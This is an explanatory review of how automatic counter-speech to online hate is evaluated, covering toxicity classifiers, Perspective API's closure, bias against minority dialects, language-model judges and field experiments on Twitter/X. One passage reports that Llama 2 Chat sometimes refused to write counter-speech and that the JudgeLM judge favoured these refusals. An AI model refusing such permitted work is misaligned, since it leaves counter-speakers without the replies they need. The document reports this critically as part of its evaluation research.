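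Part of this is simple arithmetic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. If a score $s$ were the exact probability of toxicity in that dataset, the probability in a collection where a share $\pi$ of texts is toxic would be

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid s) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.8 would then mean a 31 percent chance of toxicity when 10 percent of the texts are toxic, and only 4 percent when 1 percent are. As a model produces fewer toxic texts, false alarms make up a larger share of the texts the classifier flags, even if the classifier gets no worse. Optimising further against the same score may mainly teach the model to avoid harmless words.

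The standard test also introduces errors by cutting each text off after 20 tokens, which can shorten an innocent word into a swear word. Welbl and colleagues found that human and automatic scores tended to agree better on longer texts.

### The cost for minority groups and dialects

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models predicted texts by and about different groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. Filtering made its predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English typical of white Americans.

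Perspective's scores for the generated text also differed with the dialect of the opening. When the openings were tweets in African-American English, the filtered model had a 22 percent chance of producing a toxic continuation in 25 attempts, compared with 14 percent for the other tweets. Human raters saw no clear difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the filtered model's average toxicity at 0.02 for African-American English and 0.04 for the other tweets. With only 100 samples for each, the comparison could have missed a small difference.

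A model can predict text well on average and still be biased. Suppose a filter lets through only one in four texts about female actors. This raises the model's loss, the average of $-\log P$ per token, by at most $\ln 4$ divided by the length of the text in tokens. For 100 tokens, that is 0.014, compared with typical losses of 2 to 4, but such texts could become up to four times rarer in the output.

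*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with the medium-sized GPT-2 and four methods: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. PPLM multiplied perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 for those in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mentioned minorities.

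Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for white-aligned English. The ratio grew with stronger control, approaching 400 at the highest strengths. That figure probably exaggerates the practical harm, because a few words with almost no probability can raise perplexity enormously.

The human comparison is therefore more informative, though it used only 50 openings per dialect. Crowd-workers compared each detoxified model's continuations with plain GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but with openings in African-American English, every detoxified model was more likely than plain GPT-2 to go off topic. The crowd-workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often with these openings as with white-aligned ones.

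Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Crowd-workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier gives higher toxicity scores to harmless mentions of those groups. This matters a lot for counter-speech because replies that support a group usually have to name it, and some of the people who need support, or who write the replies, use the dialect that the classifier penalises.

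Both studies used models that are now obsolete, so their numbers don't apply to current assistants. But the same mechanism can operate in any model whose developers use a classifier trained on similar labels to filter its training data or reward its replies. Detoxify, an open classifier that a developer might now use, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in its documentation about bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups".

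### Perspective API and its closure

Perspective began in 2017 and was free throughout. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, many of them from newspaper comment sections. A user sent it a short text and received scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity and related attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Most researchers kept only the toxicity score and chose a threshold, often without reporting it.

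The program scored each text without information about who was speaking, to whom, or in reply to what. It also ignored everything after the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

A major update to Perspective in 2022 did not solve the problem. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested the updated version on examples built to challenge it and found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language.

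Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes, so the same text could get a different score a year later. Pozzobon and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. A language model tested after an update could therefore look safer than one tested before it, even if both produced similar text.

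Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data and 50 to measure online discussion. Another 83 compared it with other systems, and 18 critiqued it. When Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, researchers will no longer be able to check published scores by running the texts again. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it is offering no direct help with moving to another tool.

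Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to save their existing scores, with their dates and thresholds, before the closure. They have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. In the longer term, they propose that three academic associations set up a permanent group to oversee a replacement independent of any company. It would publish its training data and labelling rules, report results separately for each language, and record where raters disagree.

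The archive preserves old measurements but can't score a new model's output. After December, a developer who wants to compare a new system with DExperts will have to run both and score their outputs with the same new classifier.

None of the replacements that Hartmann and colleagues consider is fully satisfactory. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its name can change, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that accept a written definition of what to flag. This suits an NGO with its own guidelines, but teams that use different definitions can't compare their scores. The proposal for a shared replacement is sensible, but Hartmann and colleagues neither test such a system nor estimate its cost. For counter-speech, their most useful requirement is that the classifier take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier messages.

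### Why low toxicity is weak evidence of good counter-speech

Toxicity classifiers can pass replies that politely agree with a hateful post and flag real counter-speech, for instance when it quotes the insult it rejects. The replies below are invented, and the middle column is an estimate of how a typical classifier would rate them.

| Reply to the Norland post | Likely toxicity score | Effect of the reply |
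|---|---|---|
| "Calling Norlanders 'lazy idiots' is unfair. Most of them here have jobs." | Raised by the quoted insult | Rejects the insult and answers the claim |
| "Thank you for sharing your view. Everyone deserves to be heard." | Close to zero | Avoids the subject |
| "You make a good point about Norlanders, and many people agree." | Close to zero | Supports the post |

A developer who chose drafts by toxicity score alone would discard the only useful reply. Telling the model never to repeat insults would remove some false positives, but a counter-speaker sometimes has to name a slur to explain what is wrong with it.

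Other automatic scores only partly solve this problem. A program that answered every post with "Thank you for sharing your view" would score very well on toxicity and fluency, and probably on politeness. It would score badly on diversity because its replies are identical, but a model that produced 50 versions of the same evasion could still score well. A stance classifier that uses both the post and the reply is a better safeguard, and Hengle and colleagues included one in CoARL's reward. It could flag the third reply in the table, though it may still accept a vague objection.

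A toxicity score is most useful for flagging high-scoring drafts that somebody should read before posting. Somebody still has to check whether a low-scoring draft answers the post.

### Checks before trusting a score

An assessor can run most of these checks in a day or two with a spreadsheet and a sample of the output:

1. **Score some deliberately bad systems.** Try one polite sentence for every post, a random reply from the training data, and polite agreement with the post. If any of these comes close to the system under test, the score can't support a claim of quality.
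2. **Score the human replies in the same way.** If good human replies do badly, the fault may lie with the measure.
3. **Look for copying.** Search the training data for the test messages, their paraphrases and their references, then report novelty beside any overlap score.
4. **Find out what the controller and the scorer learned from.** If the labels came from the same source, add a second classifier trained on different ones, and see whether the ranking of systems changes.
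5. **Read what the classifier flags.** In a random sample of 100 flagged replies, 40 false alarms would mean a true rate of roughly 30 to 50 percent. Read a sample of unflagged replies too, since that is where evasions and polite agreement will be.
6. **Swap the group and the dialect.** Put different nationalities, religions and minorities into the same harmless reply, and ask speakers of other dialects to reword it. Large changes in the score reveal a bias that could affect the whole comparison.
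7. **Keep the raw replies and the settings.** Record the classifier's version, the date, the threshold, the number of replies per post and the temperature, so that somebody else can score the same replies again when the classifier changes or disappears.
8. **Compare the score with human ratings of counter-speech.** Do this separately for individual replies and for system averages, because a measure that ranks systems well may still be useless for choosing between two drafts.

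## Ratings by people and by language models

Human raters can notice problems that overlap measures and toxicity classifiers miss, such as a courteous reply that never answers the post. But they are slow, they disagree with one another, and they have to read a lot of abuse. Many researchers therefore use a language model to rate replies, which is useful only if its ratings are close to human ratings.

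### What raters judge

Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *CSEval*, chose four dimensions that earlier studies of counter-speech often used:

- Relevance: whether the reply addresses the subject of the hateful message.
- Coherence: whether it gives specific, logical arguments against the prejudice.
- Aggressiveness: how abusive or confrontational it is, with lower scores being better.
- Suitability: whether somebody could post it without editing.

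The first three are rated from 1 to 5, and suitability from 1 to 3. The table shows experts' average ratings of four published replies to a message that evidently accused Black people of being in the country illegally and unable to work. The last column gives a single score from Hengle and colleagues' formula, which reverses aggressiveness, rescales suitability to five points and averages the four ratings.

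| Reply, in summary | Relevance | Coherence | Aggressiveness | Suitability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status doesn't depend on race, and Black people do work | 4.6 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| We should all show understanding and value each other | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Is it fair to say this of an entire racial group? | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Your statement is racist and ignorant | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

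The factual reply is clearly rated best, but the scores of the other replies depend heavily on how the criteria are defined. The general appeal scored 4.8 for coherence although it makes no argument about Black people. The question got the lowest possible score, probably because coherence as defined here requires evidence and argument. An NGO that wants its operators to ask questions would need a separate rating for whether a reply carries out the chosen strategy.

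Researchers can also show raters two replies to the same post and ask which is better. This is easier than deciding between a 3 and a 4 on a rating scale, and it matters less whether a rater is strict or lenient. But the better reply may still be unfit to post, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Nine systems need nine ratings per post, but comparing every pair takes 36 comparisons.

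### Who rates, and how many replies

Most studies use experts or trained annotators, according to Bonaldi and colleagues. Experts are better able to notice a false claim or a breach of an NGO's guidelines, while crowd-workers are more like ordinary bystanders.

The crowd experiment in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* followed some good practices. The researchers preregistered their plan, randomly chose which participants saw the conversation around a comment, and had each participant rate replies from all seven set-ups in random order. They aimed for about 2,500 participants per experiment to have an 85 percent chance of detecting a small difference.

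However, they used only 20 replies from each set-up, choosing those with the most typical automatic scores. This selection represents a set-up's usual output fairly but can hide rare failures that an NGO would want to know about, such as an insult in one reply out of 50.

Adding raters doesn't make up for having too few posts. Suppose raters prefer system A's reply to system B's on 60 percent of posts. With 25 posts, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so B could still be the better system. With 100 posts it is about 10 points, and with 400 about 5.

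Rating more posts also means reading more abuse. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators access to support for this reason. Hengle and colleagues showed each hateful message with several replies to rate, which reduces the number of hateful messages a rater has to read. A full tournament between nine systems increases the amount of abuse to read, because every hateful message appears 36 times.

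### Agreement and rank correlation

Two common measures of how well a judge matches experts can give very different answers. Cohen's κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For scores on a scale, linear-weighted κ treats a near miss as a smaller error than a wide one:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

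$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average distance between the two scores for the same reply. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average distance after pairing every score from one rater with every score from the other.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), compares only the order of the replies. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of reply $i$ and $n$ is the number of replies.

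Suppose experts give four replies scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the replies in the same order, so ρ is 1. But each of the judge's scores is one point too high, so $D_{\text{observed}}$ is 1. The distances between the 16 possible pairs of expert and judge scores add up to 24, so the mean distance, $D_{\text{chance}}$, is 1.5 and κ is 0.33.

This judge would work for picking the best of the four drafts. But an operator who posted every reply it scored 4 or more would post one that the experts gave a 3. A judge that gives every reply the same score has a κ of 0, even if that score is often right, and its ρ is undefined.

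Experts don't agree perfectly either. Five people who had published papers or written theses on hate speech and counter-speech rated the replies in CSEval. In the first round, three of them rated 500 examples, and their agreement averaged 0.473 on Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ that allows for more than two raters. They then looked at each other's ratings, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. In the second round, on 1,000 new examples, agreement was 0.681. Suitability remained the most disputed dimension.

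In the third round, each expert rated a separate set. Most scores in CSEval therefore seem to each come from only one expert, and there is no way to measure how far a second expert would have agreed.

Practice and discussion seem to help raters agree. Zheng and colleagues trained five students to label the strategies in counter-speech, and their agreement ranged from 0.28 for pointing out hypocrisy to 0.44 for using facts. Two experts labelled a tenth of another sample together, then worked separately, and their agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. When they relabelled some of the replies eight weeks later, they mostly matched the earlier result. The two groups labelled different replies, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

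### The case for a language-model judge

A language-model judge can take the hateful post into account and needs no reference reply. It also reduces how much people have to read. Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024) made an early case for such judges in *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*. They prompted models to score replies and give written feedback on five aspects drawn from NGO guidelines, and found strong alignment with human ratings. Hengle and colleagues point out that this study had no expert ratings and tested only 180 replies.

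CSEval is much larger, with 7,926 generated replies to about 2,200 hateful messages. The replies come from three trained systems, including GPS and DialoGPT, and from prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hengle and colleagues used the expert scores to calibrate a judge, which meant improving its instructions without changing the model itself:

1. They showed the model some replies with their expert scores and had it draft a list of evaluation steps. They repeated this with different examples to get many drafts.
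2. They used each draft to score 500 replies and kept the drafts whose scores had the highest rank correlation with the experts'.
3. They showed the model the cases where it was furthest from the experts, had it revise the steps, and chose the best version.

The table gives rank correlations with the experts. In the second and fourth rows, the model wrote its own evaluation steps without seeing expert scores.

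| Judge | Relevance | Aggressiveness | Coherence | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, definition only | 0.532 | 0.349 | 0.435 | 0.414 |
| GPT-4, own steps | 0.626 | 0.379 | 0.582 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4, calibrated | 0.687 | 0.447 | 0.600 | 0.567 |
| Mistral, own steps | 0.360 | 0.315 | 0.366 | 0.350 |
| Mistral, calibrated | 0.372 | 0.291 | 0.349 | 0.363 |
| Llama 3, calibrated | 0.340 | 0.171 | 0.326 | 0.278 |

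The calibrated GPT-4 judge had an average correlation of 0.575 with human ratings, compared with 0.186 for BERTScore. Calibration helped GPT-4 on every dimension but hardly helped Mistral. GPT-4's correlations are high enough to make it a useful judge, but it may still misjudge many individual replies, especially on aggressiveness.

The test was also easier than it may appear. Hengle and colleagues describe calculating a correlation across the replies to each hateful message, then averaging the correlations over all messages. The replies came from systems as different as a small DialoGPT and GPT-4, so a judge could do fairly well just by recognising the stronger system's writing.

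Hengle and colleagues also asked three people to rank replies to 372 messages from best to worst. The judges' combined scores were compared with the people's rankings using NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places, and the results ranged from 0.862 to 0.898. NDCG can be high even for a random order. If the best of five replies counts for 5 points, the next for 4 and so on, random orders average 0.86. Hengle and colleagues call their results excellent but report no score for random ranking, so these figures add little evidence that the judges rank replies as people do.

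### Tournaments between systems

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024), in *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, asked a language model to choose between pairs of replies instead of scoring each one separately. They tested four models with 7 billion parameters, each in a prompted version and a version tuned on counter-speech, and included human-written replies as a ninth entry. For every hateful message, the judge compared each entry's reply with every other entry's. A win earned one point and a tie half a point.

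The automatic judge was JudgeLM, a model trained on GPT-4's verdicts about other text. People judged 720 comparisons, covering 20 hateful messages. On the 288 comparisons that all three annotators judged, their agreement averaged κ = 0.42 for messages from CONAN and 0.58 for those from Multi-target CONAN. The table shows each competitor's percentage of the points, using the larger version of JudgeLM.

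| Competitor | Human judges | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, prompted | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| Human-written replies | 17.6 | 9.0 |
| Mistral Instruct, prompted | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| Zephyr, tuned | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| Mistral base model, prompted | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Mistral base model, tuned | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Mistral Instruct, tuned | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, prompted | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat, tuned | 3.4 | 4.1 |

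Zubiaga and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two rankings, compared with at most 0.50 for the traditional measures. The 0.88 appears to be based on a mistake, because the published JudgeLM ranking puts the human-written replies third, while their share of the points puts them sixth. Correcting this lowers the correlation to 0.70. For the eight machine competitors alone, it is 0.86.

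JudgeLM therefore ranked the models accurately but rated the human replies far too low. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that it scored long, detailed answers higher, while people preferred short, direct ones. It also couldn't distinguish true statements from false ones, so a reply with an invented statistic could rank above a simple, true one.

Another bias helped Llama 2 Chat, which sometimes apologised and refused to write anything. JudgeLM tended to favour these refusals, possibly because the models that shaped JudgeLM's training often answered in the same way. The human judges had good reason to rank Llama 2 Chat lower, since a refusal is useless to a counter-speaker.

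### Twelve open models against the experts

The most thorough test so far is *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026). It compares ratings by 12 open-weight models with the expert scores in CSEval, using 1,400 human-written replies to 1,056 hateful messages. The models come from six families and have 7 to 141 billion parameters.

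Alali and colleagues gave each model three kinds of prompt. One contained only the definition of the dimension, another added an example for each possible score, and the third broke the dimension into a series of questions. Across the four dimensions, this made 144 combinations. The models also compared 454 pairs of replies to the same message. The researchers worked out the right answer for each pair from the experts' separate scores.

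The table gives the best result any model achieved. Each chance limit is the top of the range that covers 95 percent of runs with random answers.

| Dimension | Best κ, single replies | Chance limit | Best ρ, single replies | Best κ, pairs | Chance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.096 | 0.023 | 0.219 | 0.174 | 0.062 |
| Coherence | 0.191 | 0.015 | 0.421 | 0.245 | 0.065 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.106 | 0.033 | 0.431 | 0.159 | 0.082 |
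| Suitability | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.063 |

Only 38 of the 144 combinations beat the chance limit on single replies, and none did so for suitability, the criterion closest to what an operator needs to know. Mixtral 8×22B had the best rank correlation, 0.431 on aggressiveness, but its κ there was only 0.069. It ranked the replies somewhat as the experts did but gave them very different scores.

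No kind of prompt was consistently better. Larger models clearly outperformed smaller ones from the same family only when comparing pairs. Alali and colleagues also compared replies to different messages about the same group, but agreement on these comparisons never exceeded 0.130.

Scoring two replies separately sometimes worked better than asking a model to compare them directly. When Qwen 2.5 72B scored each reply for coherence and the higher score won, κ was 0.353, against 0.245 when it chose between them directly. Across all models, the difference between the two methods was not significant. The experts' scores were tied for about half the pairs, so a model that avoided declaring ties would have done badly at direct comparison.

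The model judges agreed much more with one another than with the experts. On the coherence of pairs, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a κ of 0.764 with each other, but 0.214 and 0.181, respectively, with the experts. On suitability, OLMo and Qwen 2.5 72B had a κ of 0.746 with each other, but OLMo's κ with the experts was about zero.

Averaging the scores of several language-model judges reduces random errors but preserves any bias they share, so agreement between judges can't replace a check against human ratings. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* averages the scores of three small language models, two of which also wrote some of the replies, and rightly includes human ratings as well.

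### Doubts about the models and the labels

These results may not hold for all language models. Alali and colleagues tested only open models, because others can't reliably repeat tests on closed ones, and the newest of the 12 dates from March 2025. They also made the models answer with only a score or label, even when the prompt listed questions to consider. A current model that reasons before answering might do much better, but nobody seems to have tested one on these replies.

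Some of the failures look technical. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 22B and both Command R models gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations of prompt and dimension. A 1 is the worst score for relevance but the best for aggressiveness, so these scores are unlikely to reflect the quality of the replies. Three of the four models could tell some good replies from bad ones when comparing pairs for coherence, which suggests that the problem lay partly in how they produced scores.

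The expert labels also need scrutiny. About 95 percent of the human-written replies scored 1 or 2 for coherence, 80 percent scored 1 or 2 for relevance, and half got the lowest score for suitability. None scored 5 for relevance or coherence, yet one of the two human-written replies that Hengle and colleagues print as examples scored 5.0 on both.

The experts may have been strict with short replies, or there may have been an error in recording or releasing the scores. Aggressiveness is also missing 308 scores, while no other dimension is missing more than 14. The data uses 0 for a missing score. If raters also entered 0 for replies with no aggression, Alali and colleagues would have discarded some of the calmest replies along with the scores that were actually missing.

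When almost all the scores are 1 or 2, a judge has to reproduce fine distinctions that a second expert might not have made. This lowers the rank correlation, and a judge that scores more generously than the experts also gets a lower κ. The labels could therefore explain part of the difference from CSEval. With only the definition in the prompt, a Mistral model had a rank correlation of 0.302 for suitability on CSEval's generated replies, while Mistral 7B had −0.026 on the human-written ones. The two studies may have used different versions of Mistral, but differences in the replies and their labels probably also contributed to a gap this large.

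### Why system rankings can be better than single verdicts

A judge can be unreliable on single replies and still identify the better system, because many of its errors cancel out. If it picks the better system's reply in 60 percent of comparisons and its errors are independent, it has about a 98 percent chance of picking that system on most of 101 posts.

Zheng and colleagues found something similar with classifiers trained to detect strategies. Their hypocrisy classifier was the weakest of five on individual replies, with an F1 of 0.64, but it still ranked six language models much as two experts did. Its correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.87 on Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, and the denouncing classifier's was 0.97. The classifiers for empathy and for stance towards the author didn't rank the models reliably, even though the stance classifier was more accurate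 than the hypocrisy classifier on individual replies. Researchers therefore have to test how well a classifier ranks models, as well as its accuracy on individual replies.

Averaging over more posts doesn't remove a consistent bias. If a judge overrates long replies, scoring more posts only makes it more likely that the wordiest system will rank first. JudgeLM's treatment of the human replies seems to be an error of this kind. This kind of error also fits the results of Alali and colleagues, who tested only human-written replies. Judges may be most reliable when comparing machines that write in similar ways, and least reliable when comparing a machine with a person.

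The rankings are also uncertain because they cover so few systems. With nine competitors, a measured correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9.

### A protocol for using a judge

Suppose an NGO wants to choose between four reply generators and then keep improving the winner. The evidence supports using a judge for some of this work, after a check along these lines:

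1. Take 100 posts of the kind the NGO answers, and collect one reply from each generator and one from an operator. Hide where the 500 replies came from. Two raters practise together on other material, then score all 500 separately. At a minute per reply, this takes each of them a little over eight hours, which they should spread over several days because of the abuse.
2. Test the judge on deliberately bad replies, as with any automatic score, and include a refusal, a long vague appeal and an invented statistic. A high score for any of these reveals a bias that averaging won't remove.
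3. Improve the judge's instructions on half the posts and test them on the other half. Use a judge from a different model family than the generators.
4. Look at the spread of the judge's scores. If nearly all are the same, change the prompt or the model. For direct comparisons, run each pair twice with the order reversed, because some models favour a position.
5. Calculate κ and ρ for each dimension, and put them beside the same figures for the two raters. If the judge falls far short of the raters on a dimension, leave that dimension to people. Suitability is the likeliest case.
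6. Check whether the judge ranks the four generators as the raters do. Four systems can come in 24 orders, so a judge with no ability would match the raters' order about 4 percent of the time. The sizes of the gaps between systems should look similar too.
7. If the judge passes, use it to compare new prompts and versions on many more posts. Have people rate a fresh sample whenever a new version writes very differently, for instance at twice the length.
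8. Keep a person responsible for approving each reply. Alali and colleagues suggest that people could concentrate on replies where several judges disagree, but they haven't tested this. Since judges often share the same mistakes, anyone who tries it as a way of ordering the work should also look closely at a random sample of the replies on which they agree.

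## Testing whether replies change behaviour or belief

A rating records what a reader thinks of a reply, and that reader is usually not the person who posted the hate. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, for example, the raters guessed how a stranger would react. Asking the stranger wouldn't be enough either, because people who say they intend to behave civilly don't always do so. To find out whether a reply changes behaviour, researchers have to choose at random who gets one and then compare what people do.

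### What researchers can measure

| Outcome | Sign of success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The post itself | The author deletes it | The author may be embarrassed or afraid, and still believe it |
| The author's later posts | Fewer of them are hateful | A classifier has to count them, and the author may have moved to another account or platform |
| Bystanders | Fewer like or share the post, or more are willing to object | What people say they would do in a survey may differ from what they do |
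| Belief | People become less sure of a hateful claim | They have to take part in the study, and may say what they think the researchers want to hear |
| The people attacked | They feel less threatened or more welcome | Somebody has to ask them |

These outcomes may not change together. Someone might delete the Norland post because an employer could see it and still think no better of Norlanders, although the deletion would spare Norlanders from reading it again. In the German experiment described earlier, a reply did not make Muslim readers feel less threatened. Field experiments on social media mostly track posts, likes and deletions, which are weak evidence of how the people attacked feel.

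### Human-written replies on Twitter

The best-known positive result comes from Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*. They randomly assigned 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages to four groups. One group received replies that appealed to empathy, another received warnings of consequences, a third received humorous replies, and the control group received no replies. The University of Zurich gives this example of an empathy reply: "Your post is very painful for Jewish people to read".

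Empathetic replies increased deletions by 0.2 standard deviations (SD) and reduced new xenophobic posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 SD. Warnings and humour had no consistent effect.

Users who received an empathy reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete their post than the control group, and sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets, a fall of 33 percent. These figures imply that about a fifth of the control group deleted their post anyway, and that its members averaged about four xenophobic tweets each. The standard deviation was around 13, so a few prolific users probably sent most of the tweets. This makes later hate hard to measure, because a handful of people can shift a group's average.

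### Replies by a language model on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested generated replies on the same platform, by then called X. In June and July 2024 they searched for posts by keyword, checked by hand that the posts were hateful, and randomly assigned the users who wrote them to five groups. They registered their plan in advance and analysed 2,664 users.

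Two groups received one of several prewritten texts, which either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. For two other groups, Llama 3 70B used the same two strategies to write a reply of 30 to 40 words to each recipient's post. The control group received no reply. The researchers checked the tone of every reply and sent it from an account that looked like an ordinary user's. They told the recipients about the experiment afterwards, and 15 asked to be left out.

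Two weeks after each reply, Bär and colleagues checked whether the user had deleted the post. They also collected up to 100 of the user's later posts, counted the hateful ones with a classifier, and compared their average Perspective score with that of earlier posts.

| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
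| Prewritten, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Prewritten, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Llama 3, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Llama 3, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

After adjusting for users' earlier behaviour, prewritten warnings led to 1.03 fewer hateful posts than no reply (p = 0.022). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the replies had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Neither kind of generated reply significantly improved any of the three outcomes.

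The two experiments therefore disagree about which strategy works:

| | Hangartner and colleagues | Bär and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users analysed | 1,350 in four groups | 2,664 in five groups |
| Replies | Human-written | Prewritten by people, or tailored by Llama 3 |
| Follow-up | Four weeks | Two weeks |
| Effect of empathy on deletion | Up 8.4 points | Down 2.6 points (prewritten) and 2.9 points (Llama 3) |
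| Effect of empathy on later hate | Down 33% | No significant change |
| Effect of warnings | Nothing consistent | 11% fewer hateful posts (prewritten only) |

### Whether the generated replies backfired

A reply backfires if it makes things worse than no reply. The evidence that Llama 3's replies backfired in this sense is weak. Its empathy replies reduced deletions by 2.9 percentage points (p = 0.0345), but prewritten empathy replies reduced them by almost as much, 2.6 points (p = 0.055), so the problem seems to be these appeals to empathy and not the language model. The result also rests on few deletions. If the groups were equal in size, about 38 users deleted their post in the control group and about 20 did in the group that got Llama 3's empathy replies.

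The other evidence compares generated replies with prewritten ones. Users who got a generated warning later wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got a prewritten warning (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose 2.80 percentage points more after generated empathy replies than after prewritten ones (p = 0.048). But neither kind of generated reply was significantly worse than no reply on these two outcomes. The results give an NGO that already sends prewritten warnings some reason to keep them rather than switch to generated ones, but little reason to think that generated warnings do more harm than sending nothing.

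The toxicity result is especially unreliable. The gap between the two kinds of empathy reply was 6.75 points in the raw averages but fell to 2.80 after adjustment for users' earlier behaviour. Random assignment should leave little for such an adjustment to correct, so a change that large suggests the measure is noisy. Relative change is also volatile, because a user whose average score rises from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as twice as toxic while remaining civil.

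Bär and colleagues also ran 18 tests. Twelve compared four kinds of reply with silence on three outcomes, and six compared generated with prewritten replies. If no reply had any effect, about one of the 18 p-values would still fall below 0.05 by chance. Four did, but the lowest was 0.022, and a strict correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would require 0.003. Bär and colleagues mention no correction. When they reran the analysis on all users but let the effects differ between paying subscribers and everyone else, the difference in later hateful posts between the two kinds of warning was no longer significant (p = 0.107).

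The same caution applies to the finding that prewritten warnings reduced hateful posts. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.9 posts, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.9 posts. Llama 3's empathy replies were judged not to have worked, yet in the raw averages, users who got them wrote only 0.14 more hateful posts than users who got prewritten warnings (8.18 against 8.04).

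### How small an effect the experiments could detect

Bär and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed small benefits, because their experiment was larger than earlier ones. But each comparison with silence used only two of their five groups. With $n$ users in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5 percent, and the 0.84 provides the 80 percent chance of detection, which researchers call power.

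If the groups were equal in size, Hangartner and colleagues had about 338 users in each, and the detectable effect $d$ is 0.22. Bär and colleagues had about 533 in each, and $d$ is 0.17. Bär and colleagues had nearly twice as many users in total but split them into five groups, so the detectable effect was only about a fifth smaller.

Hangartner and colleagues found a 0.1 SD reduction in new hate, which is below both limits. An experiment of their size would have only about a 25 percent chance of detecting such an effect, and one the size of Bär and colleagues' about 37 percent. An 80 percent chance requires about 1,570 users per group, or 7,850 in five groups. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD with the same probability requires four times as many.

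Information about users' earlier behaviour can help. If it predicts a share $R^2$ of the variation in the outcome, the detectable effect becomes

$$d_{\text{adjusted}} = d\,\sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

Past posting predicts future posting well, so the gain can be large. But it would have to predict nearly 80 percent of the variation in future posting to bring the limit for Hangartner and colleagues down to 0.1 SD.

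Low power also inflates significant results. Without such adjustments, an estimate in groups of 338 has to reach about 0.15 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, only estimates that happen to be too high will reach that threshold. The result for deletion in 2021, at 0.2 SD, is therefore more reliable than the one for new hate.

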